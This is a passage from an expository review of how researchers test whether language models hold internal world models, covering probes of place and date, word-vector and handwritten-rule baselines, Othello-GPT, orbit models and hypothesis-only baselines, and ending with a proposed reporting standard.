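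Averaging can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These vectors are still static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. This table covers only the names that have such a vector. Pythia is another family of language models.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
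|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia vectors, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia vectors, identified entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On years of death, the entity vectors nearly match Llama-2. On places, the result depends on the metric. Using entity vectors instead of averaged word vectors from the same Wikipedia set closes 64% of the gap to Llama-2 in R² for latitude and 54% for longitude, but only 20% of the gap in median error. R² penalises large errors heavily, so the entity vectors score much better on it by avoiding the worst errors, even though their typical error is still more than three times Llama-2's.

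### Knowing the country or knowing the map

Gurnee and Tegmark had also noted that their result could arise even if a model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could then supply the map itself, by learning each country's average latitude and longitude from its training data and assigning those coordinates to every place in that country.

R² is nearly as high for a model that encodes only each place's country as for one with a detailed map. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, using only the correct century gives an R² of almost exactly 1. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the GloVe word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and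 the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

The activations also contain some geographic detail finer than country. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear function could predict from the country, which reduced R² to about zero. A new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the remaining contribution of the static word vectors lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of this finer ordering is therefore missing from GloVe's averaged vectors. It barely affects R² because little of the variation lies within countries.

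Holding out whole regions is a better test of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For the largest model, their error measure, which is 0.5 for random predictions, rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location. Barenholtz held out continents, and every representation did worse than predicting the average of the held-out places. When the Americas were missing, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152.5°. That test is severe because the probe's training data included very few longitudes like those of the Americas.

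Barenholtz ran the same control on a claim that language models represent pain. A keyword baseline had scored at most 0.73 at separating sentences about pain from similar sentences, where 0.5 is chance, while the 25 language models in the original study had scored 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, so the language models' advantage over them was about half as large as their advantage over the keyword baseline.

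Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. Static vectors set only a lower limit on what word associations can support, because they ignore word order and context. The entity vectors, however, have an advantage because each is assigned to a specific place, even when places share a name, and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The largest language model in the comparison had 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The baseline tests only what a probe can read, so it doesn't address causal findings such as the edits to Othello-GPT's board.

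A static vector also differs from raw input because it contains learned information. The vector for "Lyon" condenses statistics from a large amount of text, whereas the letters of the name don't contain the city's longitude. If the vector predicts longitude as well as a language model's activations do, then predicting it doesn't require processing the name in context, but some algorithm still had to learn the information.

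### How word counts produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such learning can produce a map. Their main assumption is that how often two place names or dates appear together depends only on the distance between them. If *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the frequencies of two words and *d* is the distance between the places or times they name, the frequency with which they appear together is

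*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*) × *C*(*d*),

where *C* is the same function for every pair. January and February, for example, should appear together about as much more than chance as June and July do.

Word-vector algorithms compress a large table of such frequencies into its strongest patterns. When the frequencies depend only on distance, those patterns are waves. For a month at angle θ on the calendar, where each month is 30° after the last, the vector has the form

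(*a*₁ cos θ, *a*₁ sin θ, *a*₂ cos 2θ, *a*₂ sin 2θ, …).

The slowest waves have the largest sizes *a*, so the first two numbers dominate and put the months in a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places on a map vary in two dimensions, and their strongest patterns change slowly across the land. A linear probe can estimate a coordinate by adding up a few of these waves, and the faster ones add finer detail. In an idealised version of the problem, halving the squared error takes about twice as many waves on a timeline and four times as many on a map.

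Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted the table's counts of two months appearing together. Many other words are seasonal, so a word like "ski" can link December to January even if the two months never appear together.

This account supports Barenholtz's point that a readable map can come from word associations alone. But Karkada and colleagues also write that the geometry matters because "the model exploits" it in its computations, and they cite studies in which language models use such structures to add numbers and decide where to break lines. So a model may use a representation even if word statistics explain where it comes from.

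Their theory covers static word vectors, but language models also adapt to context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became more regular from layer to layer. Their examples of use also don't involve maps of cities or countries. The closest evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons that respond to location or date and ran basic interventions on them. They consider this strong evidence that the model uses these features. A static baseline can't test that claim, because it has no later layers in which an edit could change an answer.

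## What a match or a gap shows about the model

When the rules score about as well as the model, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rules that never compute the state score as well as the model.
2. If a predictor can reach a score without the state, that score is not evidence that a model has the state.
3. Therefore, the model's score is not evidence for a world model.

A match with a heuristic baseline doesn't show that the model lacks a world model. In cumulative Connect-4 with very tall columns, a full simulator has the complete state but scores barely better than a blind guess.

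When the model does better, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. The model scores higher than the rules.
2. No predictor without a world model could score higher than these rules.
3. Therefore, the model has a world model.

Premise 2 is usually unsupported, because a gap excludes only the rules the researcher wrote. A model that beats the no-flip rule in Othello might use the last-flip rule, or a rule nobody has thought of.

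### Match and gap as likelihoods

Bayes' theorem gives a more exact version of both arguments. The odds that a model has a world model, after seeing its score, are

prior odds × P(score | world model) / P(score | heuristics only).

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 99%, and a researcher initially thinks it is equally likely to have a world model or only heuristics. They think a model with a world model would score this high 90% of the time. Before testing any rules, they guess that a model with only heuristics would do so 10% of the time. They then write and test some rules, and revise the 10% guess.

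| Result of the baseline | P(score given heuristics only) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Rules also score 99% | 0.80 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Rules score 70% | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

A match changes the researcher's opinion far more than a gap does, because one successful set of rules proves that such rules exist, while a failed set is weak evidence about rules nobody tried. How far the 10% should fall after a gap depends on how hard the researcher looked for strong rules. After a match, the figure rises to only 80%, because training might not find the rules that a person found.

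Other evidence still counts after a match. Suppose editing the model's hypothesized internal board changes its moves as predicted, and this result is 16 times as likely with a world model as without one. The probability that the model has a world model then rises from 53% back to 95%.

The calculation assumes the two explanations are mutually exclusive, but they may not be. A network can use a general method for some inputs and a rule for others, as the program model did when it kept its line-1 rule.

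### Comparing individual errors

Two predictors with the same average score can fail on different inputs. Suppose a model and a rule each choose an illegal move in 100 of 1,000 positions. They should fail together in about 10 positions if their errors are unrelated, and in nearly all 100 if the model uses the rule.

Some positions are hard for any predictor, so a model's errors can overlap more with the rule's even when the model doesn't use the rule. A researcher can reduce this effect by comparing positions at the same move number and checking which illegal move each predictor predicted. After "C4", for example, the no-flip rule wrongly allows B4, F4 and D6. A model that used this rule should give those three squares more probability than other illegal squares.

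Othello-GPT makes very few errors, so a researcher could instead compare the small probabilities it gives to illegal moves, using the categories of violation from Cao and colleagues. A rule that missed a pass would favour moves legal only for the opponent, while the neighbour rule would favour moves that outflank no discs.

### Positions where the rule and the state disagree

When a rule and the true board imply the same legal moves, the model's predictions can't show which of the two it follows. A few positions where they disagree can therefore be more informative than thousands where they agree. After "C4, E3, F4, G3", the last-flip rule lists D3 as legal, but D3 is illegal on the true board. A model that consistently avoids such moves is not using the last-flip rule.

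The positions should also resemble the training data. Otherwise the model may fail because they are unfamiliar, or for another reason unrelated to the rule. The random-walk taxi model, for example, had a good map but lost track of its position on unusually long rides.

Passing this test excludes only one rule, and the researcher then has to repeat it with a stronger one. Interventions avoid this problem. If a researcher edits the model's internal representation of the board but not the move list, any rule that uses only the move list would still give the same output, including rules nobody has written. If the model's output changes to match the edited board, that is evidence against all such rules, although the model might still use heuristics to compute the board.

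### Testing what a model does with a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues proposed a different way to look for a world model, which they call an inductive bias probe. A model trained on only a few examples of a new task has to predict the outputs for other inputs, and its predictions depend on which inputs it treats as alike. A model that has learned to represent Othello boards should treat two games that have reached the same board as alike.

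To test this, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, then had it label other sequences. A board that the model hasn't seen has no correct label, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy, across 100 such datasets. The sequences "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" lead to the same board, so a model that relies on the board should always give them the same label. Two different boards should get the same label only about half the time.

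The researchers rescaled both measures so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They also trained the models on three new tasks whose answers depend on the board. The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves with one that started each task from random weights.

| Measure | Random weights | Trained on Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
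| Different labels for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| New task: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| New task: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| New task: balance of discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The study concludes that the trained model has only a weak tendency to rely on the board. But the network with random weights did as well or better on both consistency measures, even though it was much worse at the first two new tasks. If the measures showed how well a model had learned the board, the trained model should have scored higher on them.

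Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that models with better consistency scores also do better on the new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten models gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy on the three tasks, so models with better consistency scores tended to do worse. One untrained model with an extreme score accounts for much of the effect, but all three correlations stay negative without it.

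A simple heuristic might also do very well on the consistency measures. Every Othello move fills a different square, so two sequences can reach the same board only if they contain the same moves. In randomly chosen games, a model could pass by checking only whether the moves match. The researchers tried to prevent this by using 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. However, their inputs also include the shorter sequences within those openings, making 2,100 in all. About nine in ten random pairs of these inputs differ in length, so a heuristic that checks only which squares are filled would tell most different boards apart. It would also always give the same label to sequences that reach the same board. Nobody appears to have run this baseline, but it should score 1 on the first measure and about 0.9 or more on the second, well above the trained transformer on both.

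The study's comparison of boards with the same legal moves is more informative. The trained transformer scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 when the legal moves were the same. This suggests that it groups boards partly by their legal moves. Legal moves contain less information than the full board, but working them out takes more than a simple heuristic because it requires knowing which discs have flipped.

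### Objections from the orbit experiments

The orbit model's nonsensical law of gravity did not come from a lack of information in the training examples. As a control, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave a simple predictor the same examples and the true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The predictor recovered Newton's law for all five samples of solar systems.

One objection is that further training can destroy the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in unfamiliar solar systems:

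| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Further training of the last layer | 0.65 |
| Further training of the whole model | 0.05 |

Further training weakened the model's encoding of speed and of distance from the star, but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass.

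Further training can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original models predicted poorly, and a linear probe found almost no information about the energy they were meant to track (a correlation of about 0.2). After further training, the correlation was 0.71, apparently because the extra training had taught the models to represent the energy.

The probe and the transfer test measure different things. A probe can find force in the activations even if the model wouldn't use it to learn something new, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would. But given these results, a failed transfer test is weak evidence that the original model lacked the information.

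Another objection is that the model may have learned a different world model from the one in the test. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly.

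Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. They used linear probes, scored with R², to look for Newton's description of an orbit, based on the force at each moment, and Kepler's, based on the shape of the whole ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
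| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models given more positions predicted orbits more accurately but encoded force less precisely. A test for Newton's law alone would have scored the better predictor lower, even though it described the orbit accurately in other terms. Failing a test for one world model therefore doesn't rule out another. The result doesn't show that the original model had learned Kepler's description, because these were new models trained on simpler data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires the researcher to choose a candidate world model in advance.

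### Can a bag of heuristics be a world model?

Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that can be decoded and that affects its moves, and it seems to compute that representation with many local rules. People who accept both findings still disagree about whether to call the representation a world model.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the case for a world model is unproven. The original probes did not impress her, but the later linear probes changed her mind about whether the model represents the board, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove that result. She still doesn't think a readable board that affects the model's moves is enough, because a world model should also be abstract, or compressed, and easy to use for answering questions.

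Mitchell draws a comparison with models of the solar system. An orrery is a mechanical model whose planets move around the sun, and someone can read many facts directly from it. Ptolemy's ancient system also predicted where planets would appear, but by adding circles on top of circles. Mitchell thinks Othello-GPT may be more like Ptolemy's system, because its rules are specific to one board and would not adapt easily to a ten-by-ten one. She adds that people probably also use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics, but that limited memory and energy force them to rely more on abstraction.

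The main reply is that any fast parallel calculation looks like a mass of local rules when someone examines its parts. Binary addition is a good example. The method taught in school works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column overflows, so longer numbers take more steps. A parallel circuit can find every carry at once. Number the columns from the right, and let *a* and *b* be the two numbers. There is a carry into column *i* exactly when some column *j* to its right has

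*aⱼ* = *bⱼ* = 1,

and every column between *j* and *i* contains at least one 1. The circuit checks all the possible values of *j* at the same time. For eight-digit numbers, this takes 36 separate checks, counting those for the final carry. One of them is "if both numbers have a 1 in column 1, and at least one has a 1 in column 2, carry into column 3".

This looks much like the students' rule about row 4 of the Othello board, and nothing in the circuit corresponds to carrying a 1 from column to column. Yet the circuit is always right, and a single sentence describes all of its checks. The circuit can't add numbers longer than it was built for, just as Othello-GPT can't play on a larger board, but an engineer can use the same sentence to build a larger circuit. A model's failure on a ten-by-ten board is therefore weak evidence that its rules have no common principle.

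The comparison is limited because each check in the adder is exact, while the row 4 rule is sometimes wrong. The architecture that keeps a transformer from replaying the game may explain some of these errors. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that an attention head can read earlier tokens only in the form they have at its own layer. So if Othello-GPT finishes computing each board in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 have to work out the next move's flips from an unfinished board, which may be wrong in places. A collection of fallible rules may be close to the best an eight-layer transformer can do.

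This weakens the inference from "the model uses local rules" to "the model failed to learn the game properly". It doesn't answer Mitchell's question about abstraction, because a messy method is still messy when we can explain why. A more direct test would be whether a short description generates most of the rules, as it does for the adder. The mild evidence for a shared family of flipping rules in Othello-GPT suggests that such a description may exist, but nobody appears to have shown that this family accounts for most of the model's representation of the board.

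### What a formal definition requires

The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg settles part of this dispute for people who accept it. It requires that a simple function can read the world model from the activations, but it doesn't restrict how the network computes them. A bag of heuristics can therefore produce a world model, provided that a simple function can read it.

The "learned" and "emergent" conditions exclude trivial cases, in which an equally simple function could read the same thing from the input or the output. A third condition, "causal", requires the world model to determine some aspect of the output that varies between inputs.

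They illustrate the causal condition with a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at 0 made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at 1 made it write positive ones. They call a world model causally complete if it determines the whole output. The neuron is a causal world model but an incomplete one, because it determined the tone of the text but not each letter.

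A heuristic baseline can be a practical test of the "learned" condition if its rules predict the state. If a simple rule predicts the board from the move list as well as a probe does from the activations, the condition fails. If the rule does worse, the condition might still fail because another rule could match the probe. A match is therefore more conclusive than a gap, as it was for legality scores. Researchers can run a stronger test by fitting the best function of a given type, such as the best linear one, which tests all functions of that type at once.

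The rules also have to be about as simple as the probe. In chess, the patched piece-following rule recovers the exact board from the move list. If such a rule counted as simple, no chess model's board could ever count as learned. But a linear probe can't follow a piece back through a game, so the rule's success doesn't make finding a linear board in the activations a trivial result.

A baseline that predicts legal moves is a different kind of test, because it goes from input to output without describing the state. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the definition, so a legality baseline can't establish any of the three conditions. To test the "emergent" condition, a researcher could train one probe on the model's move probabilities and another on its activations, then compare them. Testing the causal condition requires an intervention or something similar.

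Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for "local" world models, which a network uses only for some inputs, and for approximate ones, which explain only part of its behaviour. They cite Othello-GPT as a network that has an internal world model but also uses brittle heuristics. For such a network, it is more useful to ask which inputs it handles with the world model and which with heuristics than to ask whether the network as a whole has a world model.

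### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take a similar approach to the question of whether language models understand anything. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of internal mechanism:

| Kind of understanding | What the model has |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing |
| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts, sometimes updated as the facts change |
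| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts |

Othello-GPT is their example of a model that updates its representation as the world changes. By this account, Mitchell's doubts are about principled understanding, so both sides could be right. The model could track the discs without a compact version of the rules for flipping them.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that more advanced mechanisms work alongside simpler ones instead of replacing them. A model could therefore match a heuristic closely on one set of inputs and still use a more general method on others.

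Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that only memorises its data has none, and understanding increases as the system's internal model captures real regularities more compactly and its predictions succeed in a wider range of conditions. He suggests that most deep learning systems have a "fractured" understanding, made up of fragments each reliable in a limited area. That would describe a bag of heuristics fairly well, and he counts it as real understanding, though well short of the scientific ideal.

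These accounts make the disagreement over names less important, but they leave some practical questions open. *Map Users and Mapmakers* points out that evidence of a board representation inside Othello-GPT doesn't show whether the trained model could infer another game's rules from examples. Using a representation and acquiring a new one are different abilities that need separate tests.

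## Whether heuristic baselines should be a standard control

Researchers who study language understanding faced a similar question in 2018, when simple classifiers did well on a popular test while reading only half of each item. What followed shows how much a simple control can reveal and how easily people can overinterpret it.

### The precedent from natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The best-known dataset, SNLI, takes its premises from photo captions. For each caption, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

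The right answer should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The classifier was picking up on the habits of the crowd workers, who often used words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions and vague words in entailed sentences. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment.

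Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On SNLI, their classifier scored 69.0% and the best published model scored 89.3%, so the classifier achieved 63% of that model's improvement over guessing the most common label. On another dataset, it scored 86.6%, above the best published system's 80.6%. They asked researchers to include this baseline in future dataset reports.

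In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models rely on specific rules. One rule says that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. In MultiNLI, a dataset that covers more genres than SNLI, 2,158 training examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. The rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". They generated 30,000 sentence pairs to test this rule and two narrower ones, and each rule gives the wrong answer for half of its pairs. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the rules were right. When the rules were wrong, the models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

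Researchers soon applied checks like these to other tasks, including visual question answering and reading comprehension, and they still find problems. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three language models write new hypotheses from the instructions that the crowd workers had received. Classifiers given only these hypotheses scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model during training to reduce the weight of examples whose hypothesis gives away the label.

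Careful validation is still far from universal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### How people misread the baselines

A high score for a hypothesis-only classifier shows that a model could ignore the premise, but not that it does. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this by rewriting premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model trained on both sentences got an average of 73% of the edited SNLI items right, so it was clearly using the premise, but it got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. A broader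 study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

A low baseline score is just as easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require the full premise. In the training data, the word "camera" combined with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" was a useful clue to the label, though a person could hardly judge from "camera" whether the hypothesis is true. The rules that McCoy and colleagues tested also need the premise, so a hypothesis-only classifier could not have found them.

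### The case for requiring a baseline

Where the rules of a domain are known, the control takes little work. The last-flip rule for Othello needs only a short script and the researchers' existing test set. By comparison, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks for their chess study.

A baseline can also expose a weak metric or leaky data before anyone builds a theory on the result. On the four-by-four grids, undoing the last move is always legal, so a perfect legality score there is no evidence of a map. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructed the situation in short synthetic stories from a language model's activations, with 98.1% accuracy. As a control, the same decoder received only the input vectors for the current sentence, before the language model had processed them, and scored 98.5%. The decoder can combine the events of a story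 by itself, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the language model keeps track of them, as the study acknowledges.

Finally, a good heuristic baseline replaces baselines that no one considers serious explanations of a model's behavior, such as an untrained network that picks a legal taxi turn 3% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings on networks with random weights. It recommends comparing every finding with a random network, but calls this a low bar. It also recommends testing explicit alternative accounts of the computation,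 and a handwritten rule is one such account.

### Objections

Researchers choose the rules in a heuristic baseline, and weak rules make their model look better. This happened when an independent review examined the claim that language models represent pain. The review concluded from keyword baselines that word choice didn't explain the models' success, but Barenholtz later showed that averaged word vectors did much better than the keywords. But researchers who skip the baseline are also choosing a comparison, usually a weaker one. If researchers publish their rules, a critic can add a better one and rerun the test, as Barenholtz did.

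A strong enough set of rules computes the state itself, which makes the comparison meaningless. Feng and colleagues make the related point that if people could list every test a model should pass, they would already have a rule-based system for the task. The solution is to report a series of rules and say which facts about the state each one computes. A jump in the score when a rule starts to track flipped discs is useful information about the task. In chess, a short search through the move list gives the exact contents of a square. The series may therefore show that a high legality score is weak evidence that a model keeps a full board, which is better to know before claiming that it does.

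Natural language has no agreed rules. Nobody can write a simulator for the situations that ordinary text describes, or list the heuristics that might replace one. This is a good reason not to require handwritten rules in every study of language models. Learned baselines can partly replace them, and sometimes do surprisingly well. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to identify which of twelve emotions a character felt, in stories that avoided naming the emotion. This method was right 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

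Interventions may directly test whether the model uses a board, since a rule that reads only the move list wouldn't respond to an edited board. A heuristic baseline therefore adds little to that test, but it still helps show how much of the model's legality score needs a board. Interventions require access to the activations and need their own controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It also warns that a network may have several mechanisms for the same behaviour, so disabling one may change nothing. The right controls for interventions are random edits and untrained networks, since a handwritten rule has no activations to edit.

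These replies support requiring a heuristic baseline only when researchers infer a world model from a performance score or a probe's accuracy in a domain with known rules. For ordinary text, researchers should use a learned baseline. For a claim that rests only on an intervention, a heuristic baseline is useful but optional.

### What the alternatives catch and cost

Test items on which a particular shortcut fails give the clearest evidence about that shortcut, but they must be built carefully, because a model might fail on them for being unusual in some other way. To avoid this, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction. This is easier in Othello, because a script can search ordinary games for positions where a rule's prediction doesn't match the true board.

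Trying to remove shortcuts from the data is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, was built with wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers couldn't rule out, but BERT, a much stronger language model, later solved it easily.

Learned weak baselines include n-gram models, which count short runs of tokens, small networks, and networks with short context windows. They can find patterns that a person would miss. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. But it's harder to say what a learned baseline has computed than what a handcrafted one has. A small network that predicts Othello moves well may have learned to track part of the board.

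Adversarial tests look for legal sequences that make the model fail, and they can find failures that nobody predicted. But their results depend on the adversary. In the chess study by Balogh and Jelasity, an adversary that always played the move to which the model gave the lowest probability did about as well as one that moved at random.

| Method | What it catches | What it can miss | Main cost |
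|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | Scores that need little or no state | Rules nobody thought of | Writing and checking the rules |
| Items that defeat a shortcut | Reliance on that shortcut | Every other shortcut | Finding items that are otherwise ordinary |
| Learned weak baselines | Patterns in the data, including unexpected ones | Patterns the baseline can't see or learn | Training, and working out what the baseline learned |
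| Adversarial tests | Rare failures that average scores hide | Failures this adversary can't find | Many model runs, and often access to its probabilities |

Handwritten heuristics work well with the other methods because they make a definite prediction for every input. Once a researcher has written them, finding positions where they fail takes almost no extra work. Adversarial testing is worth the added effort when researchers claim that a model follows the game's rules reliably rather than just usually.

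### A hand-coded player in a new game

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) scores a hand-coded player alongside random, trained and language-model players on FLUX, a two-player game invented for the study. The game starts with a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears.

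One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither player has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins when fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

The hand-coded player looks one move ahead. As Amplifier, it picks the move that does most to raise the total and keep the row long. As Shrinker, it tries to shorten the row and keep the total down. The trained player learned by trial and error over 30,000 simulated games. The language models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the written rules at the start and the current row at every turn.

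The table shows how often each kind of player beat the trained player:

| Player | Wins as Amplifier | Wins as Shrinker |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| One-step rule | 100% | 0% |
| Trained player (against itself) | 100% | 0% |
| Language models | 10–16% | 6–14% |

The study emphasises that the trained player won about 79% of its games against the language models, which won about 11%. It suggests that the language models failed because they had no stable record of the state and planned badly over many moves. It also treats the one-step rule's defeats when it played Shrinker as evidence that looking further ahead was decisive.

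The baselines support a different reading. The one-step rule won every game as Amplifier, so that role doesn't require long-range planning, at least against this opponent. The language models did about as well in that role as random moves, so they were missing something much simpler than planning. The one-step rule lost every game as Shrinker, but so did the trained player when it faced itself, so we can learn little from those losses about the value of looking ahead. The language models won more often as Shrinker than any of the other players did, which is hard to explain if they were just worse at following the game.

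Every player in FLUX could see the current row and didn't have to work it out from earlier moves, so FLUX also isn't a test of state tracking in the usual sense. The one-step rule, which uses the true state, is a baseline for planning.

The comparison has other limits. FLUX is a single small game, and the three language models were already old when the study appeared. They played 100 games in each role against the trained player but none against the one-step rule. The scoring of invalid moves is also unclear. Alaswad and colleagues write that a random legal move replaced each invalid one, which would let the game continue, yet they list invalid moves as a third outcome beside wins and losses. They describe the experiment as an illustration rather than a general comparison, and they published their code, so others could run the missing matches.

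### A reporting standard

A paper that infers a world model from a score should report the following:

- The rules, fixed before anyone looks at the test results. For each rule, the paper should say what it reads and which facts about the state it computes. The series should include a constant guess, at least one serious local rule and the full simulator.
- The code, along with each rule's prediction for every test position, so that critics can compare individual errors and add stronger rules.
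- Scores for the rules and the model on the same test split, with the same notation, metric and method of choosing a move. The paper should give error rates as well as accuracy. It should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole games or routes, because positions from the same game are not independent.
- Separate results for positions where each rule and the true state disagree, and the number of such positions. If a model makes no errors in 300 positions from different games, its true error rate on such positions is probably below 1%. With 30 positions, the same result allows an error rate of nearly 10%.
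- A claim that matches the size and kind of gap.

For Othello, the last item could work like this:

| Result | What the paper can claim |
|---|---|
| The last-flip rule scores as well as the model | The legality score is not evidence that the model tracks the whole board |
| The model scores higher overall, but fails where the rule fails | The model may rely on the rule or something close to it, with additions |
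| The model is also right where the rule fails | The model does more than apply this rule, though it may use other heuristics |
| Edits to the model's internal board also change its moves as predicted | The model uses an internal board to choose moves, however it computes that board |
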